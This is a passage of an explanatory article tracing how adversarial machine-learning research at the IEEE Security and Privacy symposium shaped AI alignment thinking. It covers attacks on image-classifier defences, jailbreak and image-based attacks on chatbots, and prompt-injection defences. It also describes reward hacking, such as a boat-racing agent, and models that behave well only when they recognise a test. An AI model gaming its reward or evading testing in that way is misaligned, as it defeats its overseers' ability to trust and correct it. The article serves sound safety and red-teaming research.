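# How the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy influenced thinking about AI safety and alignment

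## How attackers became the test of machine learning, 2016 to 2020

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (the Symposium), which researchers still often call "Oakland", is one of the leading academic conferences on computer security. It began as a small workshop, and IEEE, a professional association for engineers, has held it every year since 1980. The forty-seventh meeting took place in San Francisco in May 2026. The Symposium's papers cover malware, hardware, web security, privacy and, in recent years, artificial intelligence.

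Security researchers judge a system by what the strongest attacker can make it do. A program that has run without trouble for ten years may still be insecure if someone can find one input that breaks it. Machine-learning researchers had mostly judged a model by the share of answers it got right on a fixed set of typical inputs it had not seen in training. Between 2016 and 2020, a fairly small group of people, some from computer security, urged machine-learning researchers to adopt the security standard, at both the Symposium and machine-learning conferences. Some of them later applied it to chatbots and to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

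### One defence and the attack that broke it

The early work concerned image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixels and return a label such as "7" or "truck". In 2013, two groups of researchers publishing outside the Symposium had described what are now called adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. The alteration can be too slight for a person to see.

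A remedy came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, which they presented at the 2016 Symposium. They called it defensive distillation. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible label $i$, and then a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

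The number $T$, called the "temperature", controls how decisive the result looks, and a high temperature pushes all the probabilities towards equality. To distil a network defensively, the developer trains it at a high temperature and then records the probabilities it gives to its own training images. A badly written 7, for instance, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The developer then trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the plain labels, again at high temperature. The developer sets $T$ back to 1 before using the second network.

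Attackers usually find their alterations by following the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to learn a smoother function, with smaller gradients, so that small alterations would have little effect. They measured gradients up to $10^{30}$ times smaller. They then made 900 attempts on each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), trying to turn 100 images into each of the nine wrong labels. They counted an attempt as a success only if it altered at most 112 of the image's input values, reasoning that people would notice a larger change. The success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on the digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the photographs, while accuracy on ordinary images dropped by at most 1.37%.

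Papernot and co-authors had designed the attack in that experiment earlier, for undefended networks. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that nudges every pixel once. The same month, Nicholas Carlini, then at Berkeley, and his adviser, David Wagner, posted a short reply, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). They made three minor changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the inputs to the softmax, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of digit images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

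A more general attack followed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which Carlini and Wagner presented at the 2017 Symposium in San Jose. They wrote the attacker's problem as one of minimisation. Given an image $x$, find the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The first term is the size of the change. The function $f$ reaches zero or less exactly when the network returns the label $t$ that the attacker wants; in the version that worked best, it measures how far the score of $t$ trails behind the highest score of any other label:

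$$f(x') = \max\bigl(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ 0\bigr)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label relative to keeping the image close to the original. If $c$ is too small, the image barely changes and the label stays the same, but if it is too large, the search alters the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest $c$ that worked, and for each value they adjusted the pixels using gradient descent, the same step-by-step method that trains neural networks. They built three versions of the attack, each with a different measure of the change: the number of pixels altered, the straight-line distance between the two images, and the largest change to any single pixel.

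All three versions succeeded on 100% of attempts against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner used a looser counting rule than the original one, scoring any image that got the target label as a success however large the change, but this explains little of the gap. On a distilled digit network, the attack that minimised altered pixels changed 19 on average for a randomly chosen target label and 36 for the hardest target, both far below 112. Distillation raised the random-target average by only about three pixels, from 16 on an undefended network.

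Distillation had stopped several older attacks by flattening the gradient they followed. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to produce raw scores about 100 times larger than normal. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total magnitude of 482, against 5.8 without distillation. At temperature 1, such large scores drive the softmax to near-certainty, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The adversarial examples still existed, and the new attack could find them because it worked from the raw scores. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they rescaled the scores.

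*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposed a revised version of the defence and acknowledged that the original "can now be evaded". In the essay *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), Carlini wrote that the main thing *Towards Evaluating* had got right was its choice of gradient descent.

### Why a worst case takes a search

The two Symposium papers disagreed about the same networks because finding nothing is weak evidence when the search is poor. Two formulas make the difficulty plain. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training and ordinary testing deal with its average over typical inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$:

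$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[L(F(x),y)\bigr]$$

The attacker's version puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(F(x'),y)\Bigr]$$

Here $D$ measures how far the altered input $x'$ is from the original, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The formula takes the most damaging allowed change to each input, then averages the results across inputs.

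An evaluator can estimate the plain average by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and computing the mean. The maximum is much harder to estimate. A CIFAR10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if the attacker may move each one up or down by as much as 8 steps on a scale of 256, there are up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions of a single picture, a figure with 3,780 digits. Random draws will almost always miss the worst version, so the evaluator has to search for it, and a search that fails to find it makes the model look safer than it is. Average-case testing measures how often a system fails on a sample of inputs, while worst-case testing looks for the input on which it fails most badly within stated limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that even the second formula is not fully worst-case,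 because it averages over starting images and so gives no guarantee about any particular one.

Rare failures raise the same problem without any attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, asked the reader to imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. Suppose an evaluator runs a million random tests. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

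$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.09995\%$$

or just under 0.1%, so the evaluator will almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. Put the same system to a billion independent uses and the chance of at least one failure is about $1-1/e$, or 63%. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault by random testing, the evaluator would need about three billion tests. An attacker has no reason to draw at random, and having found the bad input once can send it again.

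### The rules of a fair attack

Nine researchers, including Carlini and Papernot, wrote the 2019 guide, and they gave three reasons for attacking one's own models. The first is that real adversaries exist wherever someone profits from a model's mistakes, as spammers and malware writers do. The researchers found the standard example, doctored road signs that fool self-driving cars, less convincing because few people would gain by it. The other two reasons apply even without a real adversary. An attack helps estimate how badly a system could fail by chance, because if a capable adversary who is trying to cause a failure cannot do so, random circumstances are unlikely to. Attacks also reveal a gap between machines and people that accuracy scores don't show, since a classifier that beats humans on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing on altered ones.

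Carlini and colleagues wanted every defence to come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argued, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, by giving the attacker absurd powers such as rewriting the network's weights. Attacks must also stay within the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger ones may be informative, but it has not broken the defence.

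Carlini and colleagues took their rule about the attacker's knowledge from cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, is that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A cryptographer may keep the key secret, because a leaked key can be replaced quickly, but may not count on keeping the method secret. Carlini and colleagues applied the same distinction to classifiers. A defence may draw new random numbers for every input, provided the attacker knows their distribution, but it may not rely on adding one fixed set of random numbers to every output. An attacker can work out that fixed set by comparing the outputs with those an unprotected model would give.

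An attacker who knows the defence will design an attack for it, which security researchers already called an adaptive attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had used new loss functions to defeat all ten of the Proposed methods they tested for telling altered images from normal ones. The 2019 guide made adaptive attacks the centre of any evaluation, and said that people who build a defence should try as hard as they can to defeat it. Withstanding well-known attacks at their usual settings, as distillation had, is weak evidence that a defence works, because those attacks were tuned against older defences.

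### How many defences fell

By the time the guide appeared, there was a good deal of evidence that the usual tests were too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that all nine held against an attacker with full access to the network, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences depended on spoiling the gradient, much as distillation had. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one in part, while staying within the limits on attackers set in each defence's paper.

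Athalye and colleagues often used simple methods. Some defences cleaned up each image with a step that gradients could not pass through, then gave the result to a normal classifier. Because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, they ran the cleaning step as usual when computing the output, but treated it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. They also listed warning signs that a reader can check without running an attack. For example, something is wrong if an attacker with full access does worse than one without it, or if an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails.

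The two defences that did not spoil the gradient both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered images. In effect, this trains the network on the second of the two loss formulas above. The better defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack, which was a real gain but still far below the 95% or so that a good undefended network scored on unaltered images.

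Researchers began testing new defences with adaptive attacks, though often inadequately. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences that their inventors had tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Florian Tramèr, then at Stanford, and three co-authors picked thirteen recent defences from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented them all. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks had beaten an earlier defence and were reused with little thought about the new one.

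Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They did not drop any after seeing the results, though, and the inventors of twelve of the thirteen agreed that the attacks worked. The attacks used only well-known techniques, and each was simpler than the attacks in the paper it refuted. The inventors had lacked the patience to work out how their own schemes might fail, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate that work.

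The Symposium hosted the first exchange over distillation, but by 2018 much of the argument was taking place at the conferences where people proposed the defences. Athalye and colleagues published at ICML, and Tramèr and colleagues at NeurIPS. Reviewers with a security background could also miss flaws. In 2024 the Symposium accepted a defence that Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reduced to 0% accuracy by changing one line of code.

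### Do tiny changes matter?

Nearly all of this work let the attacker make only small changes to an ordinary image. Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, thought this restriction had turned a security problem into a "toy game". They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling case. Spammers make their images from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film it off a screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Papernot and colleagues had suggested that a forger might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum. Gilmer and colleagues replied that ordinary forgery might work better, because a bank teller who compared the altered image with the transaction would notice the mismatch and reverse the payment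 sooner.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which made them easier to beat this way. Robustness to small changes also did not carry over to large ones. The best defence then known for handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, leaving the digit perfectly readable, the defence's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

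Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, partly dissented within the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them at will. He also argued that how much ordinary accuracy to give up should depend on how often one expects an attacker to be present. In one comparison that the paper reprinted, a particular defence was better than none only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

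Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2019 guide, which accepted much of the complaint. Carlini and colleagues called the small-change threat model "highly limited" and agreed that passing a test based on it does not make a system safe against realistic attackers. But they argued that a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, and that the test is precise enough for people to check each other's results. This argument holds when the realistic attacker has more freedom than the artificial one. A video pirate, for example, can make any change that leaves the video watchable, including a small one. The argument is weaker for a vandal with spray paint, who cannot set individual pixels. It also does not settle how to choose between a model that resists small changes and one that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures.

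## Alignment researchers adopt and dispute the security mindset, up to 2023

Alignment researchers began borrowing from computer security through a short column for *Wired*'s website, Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008), rather than through the Symposium. They took the phrase "security mindset" from it. Schneier, a cryptographer, recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about "how things can be made to fail".

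Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers plan for failure too. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, whereas security professionals plan for someone gaming the system. Alignment researchers worried about failures somewhere between the two, because an AI might search out a flaw without anyone meaning harm.

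*AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, which covered alignment theory, applied Schneier's habit to AIs that might become smarter than their designers. The entry granted that the AI is not an adversary if everything goes right. Its main example was AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence that maximises a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train AIXI to do what they wanted. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would still be working as defined, since its only goal is to maximise the signal.

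The entry also compared engineering and security in the language of logic:

$$\exists d:\ d \text{ works} \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \exists d\ \forall a:\ d \text{ withstands } a$$

A security engineer has to find a design that withstands every attack within the opponent's reach, while a bridge engineer has to find one that stands up. Surviving all the attacks tried so far does not prove that a design will withstand the rest.

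Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit he co-founded. The dialogue describes a program whose bad inputs are so rare that random use would not reach one before the end of the universe, though someone who understands the program might find one. This is a more extreme version of the system that fails once in a billion trials, but Yudkowsky drew the broader lesson that optimisation makes security hard. Optimisation here means any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes, with or without an enemy behind it.

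Applied to AI, the argument starts from the difficulty of writing down everything that people care about. Designers instead give the system a score to maximise, and the score will be wrong about some actions. Call the true value of an action $V(a)$ and the error in its score $e(a)$. The system picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \bigl[V(a)+e(a)\bigr]$$

Designers who check the score on typical actions learn how large the error usually is, but the system favours actions whose error is large and positive. Suppose the score badly overrates one action out of a million. A random choice will pick that action one time in a million, but a system that compares all million will pick it every time if the error is large enough to rank it first. A more capable system can compare more actions and so find rarer errors, though choosing by score only steers it toward errors that raise the score.

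Yudkowsky thought that imagining attacks and blocking them one by one, which the dialogue calls "ordinary paranoia", was only the easier half of the skill. A programmer with ordinary paranoia who fears that an intruder will steal the password file hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Someone with the security mindset notices that all these measures rest on the assumption that the computer must store the passwords, and has it store a one-way hash of each password instead, a scrambled version that is enough to check a login but very hard to turn back into the password. Yudkowsky wanted the same approach for an AI that improves itself overnight. Its designers should have it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, rather than bet on its improving slowly enough for someone to notice.

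*Security Mindset*, a post for alignment researchers by a professional software tester, describes what happens without this habit. One client's website had the same hole year after year because its developers kept filtering out the tester's latest attack instead of fixing how the site displayed text. The client could have used a known fix, whereas alignment researchers had no equivalent of the password hash for an AI's goals.

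### Who or what does the searching

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argued that researchers should distinguish between their reasons for assuming the worst, one of which was "You're being optimized against". That reason itself covers several situations, and average-case testing fails differently in each.

The most familiar adversary is a malicious user who looks for prompts that get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The model itself may have no bad goal. A developer who tests the model on a sample of ordinary conversations will mostly miss these prompts, because ordinary users do not write them.

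Training can also do the searching. Developers often have no formula for a good answer, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate each answer. They then adjust the main model to raise the predicted rating. The reward model may predict people's ratings accurately for almost every answer in its test set and still overrate some unusual ones. Training can move the main model away from the kinds of answer that people rated and towards those the reward model overrates, where the test results are a poor guide to the reward model's accuracy. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues compared these errors to adversarial examples. Hand-written scores have the same weakness, and the paper gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

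A misaligned model might also choose when to misbehave. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* addressed models that perform well in training but would still behave unacceptably on some input after release. A model that can tell a test from real use, and has a goal its developers would remove if they saw it, has a reason to behave well in tests. Running more tests does not help if they all take place under the conditions in which the model behaves well. An adversarial search may also fail if the misbehaviour depends on a trigger that testers cannot fake. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues could describe such behaviour only as conceivable in future AI, but they had precedents from elsewhere. Volkswagen had designed cars to evade emissions monitoring, and digital organisms in an evolution experiment had evolved to "play dead" when monitored.

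### Where the two fields met

*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* (2023) quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, who proposed an even closer link. He held that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and the reverse. He reasoned that an AI working in the real world has to stay stable when people attack it, and that attackers will probably engineer any severe failure before it arises naturally. Ian Goodfellow reportedly expected that solving security problems would solve alignment problems too.

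Taken literally, this is too strong. A model that is fooled by a forged document has a security problem, but it may still be trying to do what its developers intended. The claim about timing is also weaker for a model that chooses when to misbehave, since it may know of opportunities that outside attackers do not know about.

Christiano also proposed a practical test. After developers train a model, a red team gets access to it and tries to construct a believable situation in which the model would fail disastrously. If the team succeeds, the developers add the example to the training data and the team tries again. If the team fails, the developers have some evidence that the model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the team searched, as it did with defensive distillation.

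*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* connected the fields more directly. Carlini wrote it with Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They listed robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of a system's surroundings as separate problems, but linked robustness to alignment through the reward model. They argued that an agent trained to maximise a learned score would have an incentive to exploit the score's errors, so developers should make reward models robust to adversaries and regularly test them for loopholes. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they also wanted research on attacks to move beyond tiny changes to inputs.

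They took the same attacking approach to monitoring, advising researchers to test a detection method by planting hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether the method detects it. They also argued that expert review is not enough and that safety methods need years of scrutiny. Their example was a nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour map theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before someone found the flaw.

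### An attempt to train out rare failures

In 2022 Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, tried Christiano's kind of loop on a language model. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the project, explained its purpose in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. Following Christiano, he divided alignment into two problems: overseeing AI whose work is hard for people to judge, and making sure that it never does anything catastrophic, which was the problem the project addressed.

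Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. Their system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a second, the classifier, scored each one for injury. The system kept drawing new candidates until the classifier accepted one, and it failed if the accepted sentence contained an injury.

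The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. They then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new version after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand that the classifier scored as safe, which supplied 1,492 snippets for training.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, which supplied another 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a software tool, which supplied 4,904 more. The tool highlighted the words with most influence on the score, which it found from the gradient, and suggested replacements that would lower it.

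The team removed an ordinary snippet from the training set for every snippet they added, to keep the comparison fair. Unlike most work on image classifiers, the experiment did not restrict attackers to small changes.

| | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
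| Injuries missed in the ordinary test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary test showed no clear difference between the two classifiers, yet contractors needed about twice as long to make the second one fail. This is good evidence that average-case results can hide a difference in robustness, but much weaker evidence that adversarial training can make a system reliable. A contractor with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour, and the gains were against attacks similar to those used in training. The remaining failures were less blatant and more often involved implied or indirect injury.

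The team got the low miss rate in the ordinary test by setting the classifier to reject anything slightly suspicious. It therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, though human raters found almost no loss of quality in the sentences that got through. Ziegler and colleagues also assumed that people could always recognise a catastrophe if they examined it closely. That assumption is reasonable for a broken leg in a story, but less so for a plan written by an AI that understands the subject better than its reviewers.

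### Does training think back?

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) questioned whether security was the right comparison. Pope argued that machine learning has its own odd properties. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a network, or add together the changes from separate training runs, and often still have a working model. Similar tampering with a cryptographic protocol would usually produce nonsense or create a vulnerability.

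Pope's main objection was that AI training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. Pope accepted that users attack chatbots and that ChatGPT "quickly fails against a clever prompter". Pope also agreed that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be "thinking back" at its developers, who would then need the security mindset. The dispute was over whether they also need it when choosing how to train the AI.

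The 99% in Pope's argument is the chance that training produces an AI with good values. Redwood was concerned with a different figure, the share of inputs on which a finished model behaves well. Pope's argument also does not show that developers will choose a good training method. Training searches for a model that scores well, so whoever sets the score still has to ask what other models would score well.

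In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, observed that most plans for alignment use one or more "helper" models, such as a reward model, to train or check the main system. Training the main system to score well with a helper also trains it to exploit the helper's mistakes. They wrote that the "adversary" exploiting the helper might be no more than "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent.

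Making a system more capable may not remove the weakness. Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to play against KataGo, a Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, but they acknowledged that the result might not apply to other kinds of system.

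The danger depends on how developers use the helper. Gleave and colleagues judged the risk high when the helper supplies the training signal, and lower when the main system imitates human examples or when the helper only inspects the finished system. They called these ratings subjective. People can also repair a reward model by correcting its errors during training, though the main system may find new errors faster than people can correct them.

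Pope's own remedy leads to the same difficulty. Pope advised developers not to reward bad actions, so that an AI would not acquire bad habits, but admitted that this is hard when they use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. Whether training needs an adversarial test therefore depends largely on how often it encounters the reward model's mistakes, and neither Pope's analogies nor the Go result can establish how often that happens.

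The two sides were closer on the main system itself. Pope argued that alignment cannot require perfect robustness, since enough pain or starvation could make any person act badly, and we do not conclude that everyone has bad values. In his view, the important thing is whether a person or an AI tries to avoid such situations. Gleave and colleagues conceded that an aligned main system that attackers can exploit "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it could repair its own weaknesses. They saw only a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and were more interested in alignment methods that would still work with vulnerable models. However, a company releasing a chatbot needs more than good values in the model if a stranger can still talk it into helping with a crime.

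## Carlini and Tramèr apply the attacker's test to language models, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, users were getting ChatGPT to misbehave. In one early trick, the user claimed to study the harms of language models and asked for examples of what a model should never say. Such a prompt, called a jailbreak, gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. People had plenty of stories about jailbreaks but no good way to study them. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and nine colleagues, including Florian Tramèr, tested language models with the methods that had worked on image classifiers.

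By "aligned" they meant what chatbot developers usually mean, that a model is helpful and refuses harmful requests. They also worried that if advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, as some alignment researchers think, a single successful attack on such a system might be devastating. In the slides for a talk titled *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) asked, "Can we use adversarial techniques to test alignment?"

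### A search that missed known failures

Carlini and colleagues first tested two existing automatic text attacks. Each attack could add 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's message, and it succeeded if the reply contained a chosen piece of toxic text. When the added tokens came after the user's question, the stronger attack, ARCA, succeeded on 84% of attempts against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but on only 8% against Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid toxic replies. The lower rate could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were poor.

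To find out which, the researchers tested the attacks on puzzles they knew had answers. After the word "Barack", for instance, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", whatever came earlier. But if the earlier text ends with an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket after "Barack" instead. The researchers tried up to a million short pieces of text in front of each fragment like this and picked a continuation that appeared about once in a million. They then checked whether each attack could find any text that produced the same continuation.

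ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and the other attack, GBDA, solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks were so weak, their failure against Vicuna did not show that it was safe. The puzzles did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable either, since they tested a different model and used harmless words.

Stronger evidence of a weakness came from chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. Pixels, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts, so gradient descent works on pictures much as it did against image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model was likely to begin its reply with a harmful phrase. Once a model had begun that way, it usually continued. The attack succeeded on every attempt against all four models they tested, including two built on Vicuna. They set no limit on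 how far the picture could change, though small changes were enough.

These were small, openly available models, and their harmful answers were often useless. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would work on text-only models too. In May 2024, Carlini wrote that he and others had built text that made ChatGPT produce hateful output it would previously have refused.

### A warning from image classifiers

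Carlini took these concerns to alignment researchers on 21 July 2024, at a workshop in Vienna held by Adam Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI. Its summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), puts attendance at 129. In his talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he was a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room, and he presented his own field as a warning.

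His main example was Sabre, the image defence that the Symposium had accepted that year and he had already broken. In a recorded demonstration, the defended network labelled 92% of ordinary CIFAR10 photographs correctly. When Carlini ran the attack that Sabre's inventors had supplied, accuracy on the images he tested rose to 100%, although a gradient-based attack should lower it. He changed one character in the attack to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

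Reviewers could have caught the problem without running any code. Sabre's inventors claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits even when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). But every pixel value $x_i$ on that scale satisfies

$$|x_i-0.5|\le 0.5$$

so the attacker can turn every digit into the same plain grey square. A classifier has to give identical squares the same label, which will be right for about one digit in ten. No defence can therefore score much above 10%, as Carlini pointed out. The year before, the Symposium had accepted a paper that reported results for pixel changes of 2.5 on this scale, although a change of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other.

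The inventors also reported higher accuracy under attack than without an attack, and explained that their defence removed noise from the images. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than theirs. After he broke the first version, they added a component that their paper had not described. He broke that version by changing one more line of code, as he reported in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), and he broke a third version the same way.

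In Vienna, Carlini turned next to the field's best results, since one bad paper is weak evidence about a whole field. In 2020 the top accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack seemed to be rising steadily, and the trend would have reached about 90% by 2024, but progress levelled off. After ten years and some 9,000 papers, researchers still could not make a classifier reliable on pictures that a five-year-old can recognise.

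Carlini thought alignment researchers faced a harder version of the problem. His field could state its goal exactly and use gradient descent to look for failures, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 when a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since it has far fewer possible inputs. Carlini said it might, but he would have no way of knowing whether someone had succeeded. He could check an image defence in two days, and he did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

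He advised avoiding any problem that includes adversarial examples as one of its parts, "because if it is, you're going to lose". In 2023, Gleave and colleagues had similarly favoured alignment methods that would still work with vulnerable models.

### Can chance do what an attacker could not?

Carlini told the audience that attackers were not his only worry. He repeated the argument from his 2019 guide that if a determined adversary cannot make a model fail, randomness will not either.

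The argument is sound if the adversary would certainly find any failure that exists, but real searches can miss. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a harmful input exists, and let $s$ be the probability that the search would find one if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a harmful input exists is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If a model is as likely to have a failure as not, a search that finds 99% of existing failures and comes back empty lowers the probability of a failure from 50% to about 1%. An empty search that finds only 11.1% of them, as ARCA did on the GPT-2 puzzles, lowers it only to 47%. Carlini and colleagues could measure ARCA's success rate because brute force had already given them the answers, which nobody has for a large chatbot.

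The adversary must also be able to create every situation that could arise by chance. A tester who types messages into a chat window learns little about how the model will behave after two days of unsupervised work on someone's files. Carlini's example was a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user. But alignment researchers had already raised the case of a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and such a model would not be failing by chance.

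An attacker's success, however, shows that a failure is possible but is almost no evidence of how often it will happen in ordinary use. Brute force found text that triggered one-in-a-million continuations, and few customers will upload an image of carefully tuned noise. A developer still needs average-case testing to estimate how often a model fails by accident.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

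Fifteen months after the Vienna talk, Carlini and Tramèr joined researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere to examine how well developers tested defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) concluded that these evaluations were usually worse than those for image classifiers a decade earlier. Many developers tried only a fixed list of old attack prompts, while others ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, another leading security conference.

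They chose twelve defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user's intent. The defences worked in four ways:

- Three changed the prompt, for example by marking which text the model should trust.
- Three trained the model on examples of attacks.
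- Four used a separate model to filter out suspicious text.
- Two relied on a hidden check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

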